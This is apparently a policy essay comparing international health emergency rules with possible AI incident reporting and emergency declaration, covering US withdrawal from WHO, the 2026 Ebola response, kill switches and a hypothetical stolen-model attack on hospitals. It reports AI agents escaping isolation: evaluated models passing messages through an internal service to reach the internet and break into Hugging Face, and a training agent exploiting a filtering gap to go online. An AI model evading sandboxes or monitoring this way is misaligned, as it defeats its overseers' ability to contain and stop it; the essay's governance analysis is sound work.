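The claim about lockdowns is wrong. As Tedros replied, WHO cannot order them, and its temporary recommendations remain non-binding. The worry about censorship is better founded, because the amended Annex 1 requires countries to be able to address "misinformation and disinformation" without defining either. Switzerland made a reservation to this requirement, citing freedom of expression, but accepted almost everything else. The United States could have done the same, so the requirement does not explain why it rejected the whole package.

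### Money, and the rules that remain

The United States had supplied roughly a sixth of WHO's income. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and expected to lose more than 2,000 posts. Other donors were also reducing aid, so the American exit does not account for the whole cut. The United States left without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million. The 1948 act of Congress under which it joined made payment a condition of leaving, but American officials disputed that they had to pay first.

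In May 2025 WHO's remaining members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20%. Margaret Chan had failed to get a 5% increase in 2015. China promised $500 million over five years. Trump's order had criticised WHO for giving in to its members' political influence, but the American departure gives China more influence within the organisation.

Leaving WHO did not release the United States from the IHR. A country can be a party to the IHR without belonging to WHO, and Phelan and Gostin treat the two statuses as legally separate. Rubio and Kennedy implicitly accepted this when they said the amendments would have bound the country regardless of its withdrawal.

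The United States is still bound by the 2005 Regulations, with the small changes made in 2014 and 2022. It must maintain a Focal Point and notify WHO of any possible international emergency. It need not create a National IHR Authority, and it does not recognise the pandemic emergency, though any pandemic emergency would also be a PHEIC, which it does recognise. When it accepted the 2005 rules, it made a reservation that it would carry them out in line with its federal system, in which its states hold many public health powers.

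One of those states, California, joined the WHO-coordinated outbreak network GOARN in January 2026, just after the withdrawal took effect. It can share staff and information through the network, but it can't take the federal government's seat at the Assembly.

### Ebola without WHO

The Ebola epidemic of 2026 was the first large outbreak to test this arrangement. In *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time*, a study for the health policy organisation KFF, Michaud and Kates (2026) compare the American response with earlier American responses to the outbreaks that began in West Africa in 2014 and in Congo in 2018.

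| | West Africa, 2014 | Congo, 2018 | Congo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early US money | $21 million provided in six months | $98 million provided in about a year | $375 million pledged in two months |
| CDC opens its emergency centre after first confirmed cases | 110 days | 10 months | 2 days |
| Lead agency | US Agency for International Development (USAID) | USAID | State Department |
| Formal coordination with WHO | Yes | Yes | No |
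| Entry to the United States | Screening and monitoring | Screening and monitoring | Bans |

The money row makes 2026 look somewhat better than it should, because it compares a pledge with money already provided. The epidemic was also growing much faster than either earlier one. Still, the United States had offered 41% of all international pledges by mid-June, the same share it had supplied in West Africa. In August the U.S. Department of State's *Ebola Response Update* (2026) put U.S. direct assistance at more than $512 million and claimed that the country remained the largest donor. UVA Miller Center's *America knows how to defeat Ebola* describes a slow start followed by $727 million in reported commitments. The totals come from different dates and may count different things, but either one would make the United States a major contributor.

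The money went through other UN agencies and private aid groups. The CDC had 23 staff in the field in Congo and more than 100 in Uganda, which had far fewer cases. Michaud and Kates warn that having no formal ties to WHO could obstruct communication as the response continued. They found no example of serious harm from the lack of ties by July, though their study covers only the first two months.

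Critics object more to what happened before May. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The Ebola Outbreak Is a Test of International Health Cooperation* links the exit and the aid cuts to the virus spreading unnoticed for months. Axios' *Ebola outbreak raises alarms about Trump's global health moves* (2026) quotes an aid group's director in Congo as saying the cuts had left the region "dangerously exposed". The administration replied that it had built a strong screening and monitoring system since 2014 and was funding up to 50 treatment clinics. Turse's *Trump Administration Tries to Shift Blame for Ebola Response* (2026) accuses the administration of blaming others after cutting support for front-line health workers.

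The cuts are a more plausible cause of late detection than the formal exit. The exit came less than four months before WHO received its first alert, on 5 May, and the provincial laboratory's test would have missed the virus regardless of which countries belonged to WHO. The American response suggests that a country can leave an international body and still give generously in a crisis. But it then chooses what to fund and when, and other countries cannot plan on its help.

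The United States barred entry to anyone, including US citizens, who had been in Congo in the previous 21 days, and to foreigners who had been in Uganda or South Sudan. It had imposed no such bans in the two earlier epidemics. Australia and Canada imposed similar bans in 2014 as full members of the WHO, so the US withdrawal alone does not explain the American bans.

### When the missing state hosts the developers

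An American refusal would hurt an AI alert system more than it has hurt WHO. WHO lost its largest donor but kept most of its information, because most dangerous outbreaks begin outside the United States. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all American. If Washington stayed out of an AI body, no member government would be obliged to pass on what these companies knew, and members would learn about many incidents only from victims, journalists or the developers.

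The opt-out rule would not solve this problem. No international organisation can make AI rules that bind every member that stays silent, as the Assembly can with health rules, so governments would first have to create one by treaty. Even then, treating silence as consent mainly brings in states that have no strong view. More than 180 states accepted the 2024 amendments this way, but the United States, which had first proposed amending the rules, rejected them.

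American officials have openly opposed international control of AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticised burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct in international forums and directed agencies to counter Chinese influence there. At the UN Security Council that September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American mission called the panel an overreach, although it can only assess evidence, not regulate. A week later, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

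The same government has accepted narrower kinds of cooperation. It belongs to the international network of AI institutes, which works on measurement and imposes no duties. Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system. These statements came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A worse incident could change the American position, much as SARS led governments to finish revising the IHR.

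Countries without leading AI developers also have little to bargain with. Indonesia could withhold a virus that vaccine makers needed, and African governments now use access to their pathogens to ask for a share of the resulting products. A country that only uses AI has nothing equivalent to withhold. Its strongest bargaining tool is access to its market, which the EU already uses when it requires developers that sell there to report serious incidents. Smaller countries would have to act together to have similar influence.

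Another route is to follow the influenza framework, in which companies sign contracts with WHO themselves. An American developer could agree to warn an AI body about stolen weights, even if its government had not joined, and the body could give it early warnings from other companies in return. Such a contract would be weaker than a law, because a developer could decline to sign it and Washington could forbid the sharing of sensitive information.

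Any treaty on AI incidents should also keep the duty to report separate from membership of the organisation that receives the reports. The United States could leave WHO in a year, but it still has to tell WHO about a dangerous outbreak because that duty does not depend on membership.

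## Where does the comparison between outbreaks and AI incidents break down?

The governments that wrote the IHR were thinking mostly of pathogens, which usually have no owner, travel with people and goods, and cannot be switched off. AI systems differ on all three counts. Some of these differences would make rules copied directly from health fail, and others would make the rules easier to apply.

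### Ownership

Nobody owns a wild virus, so any doctor who sees a patient can send a sample to a laboratory. An AI system usually belongs to a company, and Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write in the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. If only governments had to report incidents, the duty would not cover the companies that hold most of this data.

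In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name the other four, so outsiders cannot tell which countries were affected. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee may propose that the company disclose an incident, but if staff disagree, an internal safety group decides.

Regulators also have an advantage in AI incidents that they lack in outbreaks, because they can give orders to the system's owner. Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens are a closer match to AI companies, and some governments already make them report accidents directly. AI rules should similarly bind companies as well as states. They also need to deal with blame, since a company that reports its own system may seem to admit fault, while a government that reports plague does not. According to *Frontier Safety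 Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the EU's code of practice addresses this by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

### Territory

Under the IHR, a state mainly reports events on its own territory. Suppose a developer trains a model in the United States, rents servers for it in Ireland, and someone in Brazil uses it to break into a Brazilian hospital. Brazil sees the damage, Ireland may be able to obtain the server records, and the United States has power over the developer. Each government could reasonably expect one of the others to send the report.

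Laws differ on which AI incidents must be reported. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach, while Californian officials said it fell below their state's reporting threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions in force on reporting serious incidents, with deadlines that cannot be compared. Some countries use older reporting channels with their own triggers, such as leaked personal data, interrupted services or suspicious payments, so even a severe AI incident may not have to be reported if it involves none of these.

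Outbreaks, like AI incidents, can cross borders, and the International Health Regulations allow several states to report the same one. Congo and Uganda both had cases of Bundibugyo virus in May 2026, and neither had to decide which country the outbreak belonged to. A treaty on AI could require a report from any state where the developer, the servers or the victims are, since duplicate reports do little harm. Deciding which state must report is therefore mostly a drafting problem, but a treaty cannot help a government that has no legal means of learning what happened.

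### Cause

Health officials can report an illness before they know its cause, since an unexplained pneumonia is their concern whatever caused it. This practice is harder to apply to an incident in which AI's part is only suspected. An unexplained power cut could come from a storm, a worn-out transformer, human hackers or an AI agent, and only the last would concern an AI contact point.

If every unexplained computer failure counted as a suspected AI incident, the contact point would receive far more reports than it could read, but accepting only proven cases would mean learning of incidents too late. South Korea's guidance for financial firms requires a report even when there is only a concern that an incident may occur. That is manageable for a financial supervisor, which already deals with faults of every kind at a limited number of firms.

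An AI contact point could rely on such bodies to handle the first reports and pass on those with some sign of AI involvement, such as an unusually fast intrusion. GovAI also wants more reliable "agent attribution", the ability to trace an action to a particular AI agent. That would help with agents running on a developer's servers, but someone using a downloaded model could probably remove the identifying marks. This objection is harder to answer than the one about territory, because no treaty wording can supply the missing evidence.

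### Shape

Some AI harms, such as the signs of mental distress among ChatGPT users, build up with no clear start, so a system that waits for an event will miss them. The same is true of some diseases. Tuberculosis is always present in many countries and kills more than a million people a year, yet it has never been declared a PHEIC. Health services track it through routine statistics and look for unusual rises.

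*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies this approach to AI. It estimates the rate of incidents relative to AI use, corrects for late reports, and uses statistical models to distinguish surges from a steady background. The data come from a public database of incidents reported in the media, which omits many minor events and overrepresents famous ones. The results therefore describe patterns of reporting, not the true rate of harm. The paper also acknowledges that other analysts might draw the line between background and surge elsewhere.

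*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains why a raw count of incidents can mislead. The number of reported incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely people are to notice and report an incident. Suppose monthly reports quadruple in a year, but use has tripled and journalists have become twice as likely to cover an incident. The growth in use and coverage alone would have produced six times as many reports, so the harm per use has fallen by a third.

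Epidemiologists often have to guess how many people have been exposed to a pathogen. AI developers know how many people use their models and for how long, so rates of harm could be easier to calculate for AI than for disease if companies shared those figures. The comparison with health holds here, but it is with routine disease statistics rather than emergency alerts, which are poorly suited to ongoing harm in either field.

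### Rivalry

Governments hide outbreaks mainly to protect trade and their own reputations. They have another reason to hide AI incidents. If a government reports that a model has broken into a well-defended network, rival states learn what the model can do and may also learn which weakness it used. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the United States and China both put national advantage ahead of cooperation. China cannot accept checks that would let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training, and the United States can regulate its companies at home if it wants to.

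Governments have kept military secrets about disease outbreaks too, as with the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak. But an outbreak report need not contain everything a government knows. WHO can warn other countries by reporting the place, the symptoms and the number of cases. An AI warning could similarly include the kinds of systems an agent is attacking and how defenders can recognise it, without details of how the developer built the model.

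Rival companies have agreed to share some of this information. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes an agreement that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is unclear how much the companies use it. All four are American, so the agreement is weak evidence of whether the US government would warn China's.

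Wilkinson and colleagues suggest setting up diplomatic back-channels before a crisis, like the telephone lines between Cold War leaders. These channels would suit a short warning about an attack in progress better than regular reports on advanced models. If a treaty required states to report military AI systems the way they report outbreaks, they would probably either not sign it or not comply.

### Speed and control

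The IHR give countries 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to report it, or three days in total. An outbreak that doubles every week grows by about a third in that time, which is bad but seldom changes what officials must do. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem, and that many agents could do a great deal in three days.

A developer can also stop its system, which no health ministry can do to a virus. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company controls models during training, during internal use and after release. For research, the company relies on a central system called Control Room, which tracks every job in which a model produces output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job, and it also stops if the system itself fails.

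According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's halt works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each researcher writing a stop function into a program. It can take up to 35 seconds because the infrastructure briefly stores each permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to cut this delay to zero.

The 35 seconds start only when someone, or an automatic monitor, has decided to stop the job. Hours can pass before that, as they did in an incident two months earlier. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that should have had no internet access found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and a staff member acknowledged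 it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

That was much slower than OpenAI's own rules allowed. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert belonged in that class, as an agent reaching the internet presumably would, the pause came two hours late. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers of the network.

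The new system would have shortened the last step. It may not have shortened the two and a half hours, which staff could have spent either trying to stop the run or deciding whether to stop it. The system also covers only research. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's training, automatic filters and monitoring. After release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious users, which takes longer.

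The IHR deadlines are too slow for a first warning about AI, but warnings are still needed even when a developer can halt the system quickly. Passwords that an agent stole remain usable after it is stopped, so their owners need to be told to change them, and another developer may have the same security gap in its network. A health ministry assesses an event before telling others, but an AI developer could stop the system, warn the likely victims within an hour or two, and then complete the assessment.

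### Remedies

WHO's emergency advice is mostly about people and goods, so most of it would be useless against an AI agent. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments and companies to prepare shutdown procedures, circuit breakers that cut off a system when it crosses a limit, and ways to distribute software fixes quickly. Developers could also block certain users, and cloud companies could withdraw a dangerous system's computing power.

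These measures are in one way easier to carry out than WHO's, because a few companies could do it, whereas travel advice works only if nearly 200 governments follow it. A fix to a model that runs on its developer's servers can also reach every user at once, while a vaccine has to be given to each person separately.

American politicians disagree about who should be able to order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system. A bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026 would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down such a system. Senator John Kennedy's bill would leave control of the "kill switch" with the companies, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. That month Governor Gavin Newsom of California told state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. Stan also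 reports doubts among experts that a switch is enough, because large models run in data centres around the world that engineers design to keep running if any one part fails. A developer may not control all of those data centres.

A shutdown could also do great harm. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a simultaneous failure of the major AI providers could bring down the banks, hospitals and food distributors that depend on them, and an order to switch off several providers would cause such a failure. A travel ban does heavy damage to the country with the outbreak, but a shutdown would harm users everywhere. The IHR's principle of restricting no more than necessary therefore still applies to AI, though its list of measures does not. Blocking one group of accounts, or removing a model's access to the internet, would often be enough.

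### Models that anyone can download

Everything so far about halting a system assumes that its developer still controls it. But some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then run a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, states that nobody can recall or contain such a model after its release. Users can remove its safeguards by training it further on new data, a cheap process known as fine-tuning, and even well-meaning users may weaken them by accident. A licence that forbids misuse is hard to enforce.

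An AI system most resembles a spreading pathogen when nobody knows how many copies exist or who has them, modified versions are appearing, and the original developer cannot shut it down. Officials would then have to protect potential victims, for instance by fixing the software that the model attacks, much as health services vaccinate people against a virus they cannot eliminate.

Unlike a virus, a harmful AI model with published weights spreads only when people choose to copy it, and running a large one requires expensive hardware. But an outbreak can die out, as SARS did in 2003, while a model that thousands of people have saved will still work in ten years. An emergency involving such a model might have no natural end, and its three-monthly reviews could continue as long as those for polio have.

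The EU's code of practice emphasizes safeguards before release because developers can do little to monitor downloadable models afterward. That is sensible, but it means the most useful alert about such a model comes before its release.

### Where AI may be easier

WHO has to watch for outbreaks in every district of every country, while only a small number of companies train the most advanced models. A regulator could identify and contact all of them in a morning. This advantage shrinks as more companies catch up, and it does not apply to the many people who modify published models.

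AI systems can also leave better evidence than patients do. Patients forget whom they met, but a complete log records what an agent did and when. OpenAI says it monitors all use of its most advanced models in research and inside the company, and estimated in August that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. That is enough to tempt a less careful company to skip it. GovAI wants the law to specify the data that developers must preserve.

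The last advantage is that developers can test a model before releasing it, while nobody can test a virus before it appears. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally the documents would amount to a "safety case" of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use, much like Ortega's "national security case". OpenAI calls such a safety case an aspiration, because each more capable model may behave in ways its developers did not expect.

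Testing AI models is itself risky. The July breach of Hugging Face happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they left messages for one another in an internal service for storing software components and then reached the internet through it. The case resembles a pathogen escaping from a laboratory. A rule that applied only before public release would have missed the breach, so monitoring would have to start when training does.

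## Could anyone declare a global AI emergency?

As of late 2026, no person or organisation has the power to declare a global AI emergency. In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but gave neither an emergency role.

The UN General Assembly's *A/RES/79/325* (2025), which set up both bodies, limits the panel to one "non-prescriptive" summary report a year and some shorter briefs. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It makes no recommendations, and Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a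 widening US-China divide* that the panel's co-chairs feared recommendations would politicise its evidence. Avoiding recommendations is reasonable for a scientific panel, but a body that gives governments no advice can hardly manage an emergency.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened it by calling for a global governance mechanism, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs found governments converging: AI's benefits and risks, the gaps between rich and poor countries, human rights, and the need to cooperate. None of them concerns emergencies.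 *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, finds that states' written statements said very little about where to deal with AI risks to peace and security. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

The UN Security Council has the closest existing power, since it can declare a threat to international peace. It did so for Ebola in September 2014, six weeks after WHO declared an emergency. But the United States and China can each veto such a decision. The Secretary-General can bring a danger to the Council's attention. Guterres did so over Gaza in December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed the resolution that followed.

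### What the proposals take from health

Truby comes closest to copying the whole IHR system, proposing a shared definition, national contact points, and a severity scale for deciding when an incident becomes an international alert. A global coordinator within the UN, roughly equivalent to WHO's Director-General, would convene governments quickly. The plan goes beyond the IHR in two ways. Governments would agree on ways to send authenticated messages by older means such as radio, because false messages could flood the usual channels. They would also list containment measures in advance, such as slowing down risky AI services or switching critical infrastructure to manual control.

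Truby does not say who would appoint the coordinator, or whether the coordinator could act over the objections of the country concerned. Article 12 of the IHR lets WHO declare an emergency despite such objections. A coordinator without that power could call meetings but not declare an emergency. A later essay by Truby, summarised in the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, proposes a single authorised channel for communicating with an AI system more capable than any human team, a measure with no equivalent in health.

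The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, concentrates on the earlier steps. It wants common reporting rules, secure ways to share information, early warning systems and a coordinated response. It also campaigns for "red lines", limits on AI that nobody may cross. Crossing one could trigger an alert, as a single case of smallpox does. But governments would have more reason to hide a crossed red line, because it breaks a rule, while smallpox can appear in a country that has done nothing wrong.

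Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the leading powers will agree to much before a disaster, so they want governments to draft agreements now and adopt them afterwards. They cite a treaty amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, which American officials had fully drafted years before governments were ready to adopt it in Kigali in 2016. An AI draft would fix the main duties and leave other parts as modules that negotiators could match to the crisis. Governments would also prepare domestic emergency powers that start automatically under conditions set in advance and that courts could review.

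The history of the IHR supports this approach, because SARS pushed governments to finish a revision they had already begun. But the negotiations after COVID-19 were disappointing, so a crisis may not be enough. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that agreement is more likely when a crisis harms all the major powers at once and nobody disputes its cause. Even if governments prepare a draft in advance, its success may therefore depend on the kind of crisis that occurs.

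In an NUS essay, law professor Simon Chesterman and computer scientist Wendy Hall call for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments share information about the most advanced models. These tasks resemble WHO's routine work. Chesterman and Hall do not list declaring an emergency among them, although they warn against waiting for a crisis.

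China and the United States have so far prepared for AI emergencies mainly through domestic measures. China's general emergency system has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China's leaders have begun to apply this approach to AI. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that China should build systems for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. A national standards committee had already drafted a guide to emergencies involving generative AI. The four phases match several of the seven steps in the health system, but they operate within one government, so they don't depend on persuading countries to report emergencies to an international body.

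The American measures are looser. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release, and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI-related security flaws. The Progressive (2026) complained in April that California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act deal with ongoing oversight but have no plan for a crisis. The federal shutdown bill that Lieu and Moran introduced in July would partly fill that gap. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion article in the Oman Observer, proposes a council on AI risks that reports every week to a single White House official. That official, whose role would resemble the WHO Director-General's, could order extra tests and convene an emergency response.

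### Who could hold the power?

Whoever declares an AI emergency needs a legitimate claim to speak for other countries, quick access to the facts, and at least grudging acceptance from the United States and China. According to the UN panel's report, the two countries hold about 90% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

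| Candidate | Legitimacy | Access to facts | Acceptance by the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General | High, with 193 member states | Poor | China perhaps, the US unlikely |
| New AI agency | Depends on who joins | Poor at first | Neither at first |
| Network of AI institutes | Limited, with ten members | Best, but mostly voluntary | The US belongs, China does not |
| European Union | High inside Europe | Good for models sold there | Neither, outside the EU market |
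| Coalition of states | Limited to its members | Depends on which companies they host | Probably one or the other |

The **Secretary-General** can speak for more countries than anyone else but has no AI inspectors and receives no incident reports. American officials have rejected central control of AI, and Tanner and colleagues note that the United States sent only a working-level delegation to Geneva. The Security Council recommends candidates for the post, and any permanent member can veto them, so a Secretary-General who wanted a second term would have a reason not to offend the United States or any other permanent member. Guterres's term ends this month, and the next Secretary-General may have other priorities.

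Chesterman and Hall expect the new agency to start with willing governments such as Britain, India, Japan and the Gulf states, without waiting for the United States and China. Their reasoning is sound for setting standards but weaker for declaring emergencies. Without those two countries, the agency would be like a WHO whose members seldom had outbreaks, and it would learn of many incidents only after they had hurt someone.

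Wilkinson and colleagues prefer the **network of AI institutes**, whose members already test models together and have agreements with leading developers. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreed with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. No other candidate starts with that much access. But the June order gave the lead on advanced models to the Treasury and two security agencies, and only a consulting role to the institute's parent body, so the institute would struggle to commit the US government to an international alert. China would also have little reason to trust alerts from a group it does not belong to.

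The **European Union** is the strongest regional candidate because developers that sell there must report serious incidents, and its AI Act lets the European Commission order a general-purpose model off the market. Africa CDC's mpox declaration shows that a regional body can act before a global one. However, many Americans would see an EU alert about an American model as a trade measure, whatever the evidence.

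Governments could also form a **coalition**, but rival ones already exist. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. The American-led Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains for chips and AI, has 24 signatories. Neither group has an emergency role. If both acquired one, each could issue alerts about the other side's models, and countries in neither would have to decide whom to believe. Africa CDC and WHO settled on a joint mpox plan within a month, but they had far less reason to disagree.

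The most workable arrangement would probably have the institutes establish the facts and the Secretary-General, or the Secretary-General's appointee, make the announcement. China would have to take part in the technical work, perhaps through its own institute on equal terms. There is a little common ground to build on. FES, the Geneva office of a German political foundation, describes a study of eight jurisdictions, including the United States and China, that found overlapping efforts to protect model weights and report incidents.

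### A stolen model in three countries' hospitals

Suppose an AI alert body existed and had copied the health rules word for word. On a Wednesday, a Californian developer finds signs that someone has copied the weights of one of its models, and no government knows yet. The developer has signed the EU's code of practice, so it has until Monday to tell the AI Office. SB 53 does not yet require a report because the theft has injured nobody.

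At **hour 0**, 2 a.m. on Saturday in London, AI agents running the stolen model break into a group of hospitals in northern England and lock the patient records. Staff switch to paper and send ambulances elsewhere. Under current arrangements, the hospitals can call Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which can help them isolate their networks. Nobody has a reason to suspect AI yet.

**Hour 4.** Hospitals in Nairobi and São Paulo fail in the same way. Whenever defenders block one route, the intruders find another within minutes, faster than human attackers usually do. Security agencies can swap technical details informally, as they did during WannaCry, a May 2017 attack that locked computers and demanded payment. But none of the three governments has to tell any office that it suspects AI involvement. Even rules copied from the International Health Regulations would not guarantee an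 early report, because Britain could take the full three days they allow and say nothing until early on Tuesday.

**Hour 9.** Investigators recover some of the agents' working notes from a hospital computer. The UK's AI Security Institute thinks it recognises the model, which it tested before release. Its staff can phone the developer, but the developer's lawyers want to be certain before anyone confirms the theft. Under a copy of Article 10, the alert body would ask the American contact point to verify the theft, and the contact point would owe a first reply within a day, but no such duty exists now. If the developer accepts that its model is endangering patients, SB 53 gives it 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police, but nothing obliges that authority to tell Britain, Kenya or Brazil.

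**Hour 12.** The head of the alert body forms a preliminary view that this is an emergency and must now consult the country where it is happening. Article 12 assumes it is obvious which country that is. Here, three countries have victims, a fourth has the developer, and the agents are running on rented servers in a fifth, Malaysia. The three countries with victims agree at once that it is an emergency. The American government calls the evidence thin and asks for time, so the 48 hours allowed for reaching agreement begin. Without an alert body, the Secretary-General could write to the Security Council, or Britain could request a meeting as a permanent member, and either step would start a debate.

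At hour 60, on Monday afternoon, the two sides still disagree, and the head takes the matter to the expert committee. If its members have cleared their diaries, they could meet that evening and the declaration could go out around hour 66.

Wilkinson and colleagues recount that WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and that a security researcher stopped it that same evening by registering a web address. A body following Article 12 would still have been consulting by then. In 2026 Tedros saved some time by declaring the Ebola emergency before the committee met. An AI body could go further and cut the consultation to two hours, which could allow a declaration on Saturday afternoon, the day after the attack began.

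Hospitals everywhere would be advised to close remote access and fix the weakness that the agents were using. Cloud companies would be asked to search for the stolen model's files using identifying details from the developer, though the thieves could disguise the files. Other governments would be told that they need not block the developer's own service, because the company controls that copy.

Cloud companies could do most of this today if they chose to, and Malaysian police could seize the servers. Compelling anyone would be harder. According to TIME, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has warned that British officials lack emergency powers to make technology companies share information or to restrict public access to their models. The government's proposed inspection clause might give officials some of the power to demand information, but only if Parliament passes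 it. Nobody can recall the stolen weights, so the thieves could start again on other servers the following week.

The most useful message in this story is a warning to hospitals in every other country, and it does not depend on the declaration. At hour 4, agencies in three countries knew how the intruders behaved and how they got in, which was enough to send the warning. Waiting to learn which model was involved and who owned it, and then waiting for the consultation, would delay it by more than two days.

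### The case against a declaration power

Suppose an AI body received 1,000 reports in a year, five of them serious, and its test made errors at the rate that Edelstein and colleagues found for Annex 2. It would flag nearly all of the five serious reports and wrongly flag about 600 others. People would then judge the flagged reports, and in health they have been strict. WHO assessed hundreds of events in 2025 but declared no new PHEIC, and critics have attacked it far more often for declaring late than for declaring early. Still, an AI body would have to decide in hours and on weaker evidence than WHO, so it would make more mistakes.

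The Center for AI Policy's *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* (2025), an article based on an American exercise with public safety officials, describes firefighters answering the third automatic alarm of a shift at the same shopping centre. Unlike firefighters, who have to respond every time, governments could ignore AI alerts, and some would stop reading them after a few mistaken ones.

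An alert could cause panic. If it named a model that banks and hospitals use, many could switch the model off at once, and the disruption might do more harm than the original incident. But silence can also lead to shutdowns. During WannaCry, some hospital trusts in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time. A clear message about who was at risk, and who was not, would have spared some of them the shutdown. The danger therefore comes mostly from vague alerts, and officials can reduce it by writing the text in advance.

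**Trade.** An alert about a leading model will nearly always hurt an American or Chinese company. A government could press for an alert to damage a rival, or use a justified one as an excuse for a ban it already wanted. After South Africa reported Omicron, other countries restricted travel against WHO's advice, although they had no commercial rival to hurt. With AI, the commercial motive would be strong. Publishing the evidence and letting alerts lapse quickly would help, but wouldn't stop a determined government, because a country can restrict imports without any alert. The body issuing alerts could not prevent a ban, though its refusal to endorse one would have some value.

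The objection that alerts change nothing has the most support from the record of health emergencies. States often ignore WHO's advice on travel, and a declaration does not release any funds. The WannaCry cyberattack is an even clearer example. Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness behind it in March 2017, two months before the attack, but many organisations, including parts of the NHS, had not installed it, so another warning might have done little.

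Audrey Tang (2026), Taiwan's cyber ambassador, said at an event in February that diplomats think in years while AI crises unfold in milliseconds. Declaring an emergency faster would solve only part of this problem, because someone at each hospital would still have to install the fix on a Saturday night. Governments could decide in advance that an alert releases money for emergency staff at small hospitals, or that it requires cloud companies to search their servers within hours. Both would need national laws, and no government has yet passed a law that an international AI alert would trigger.
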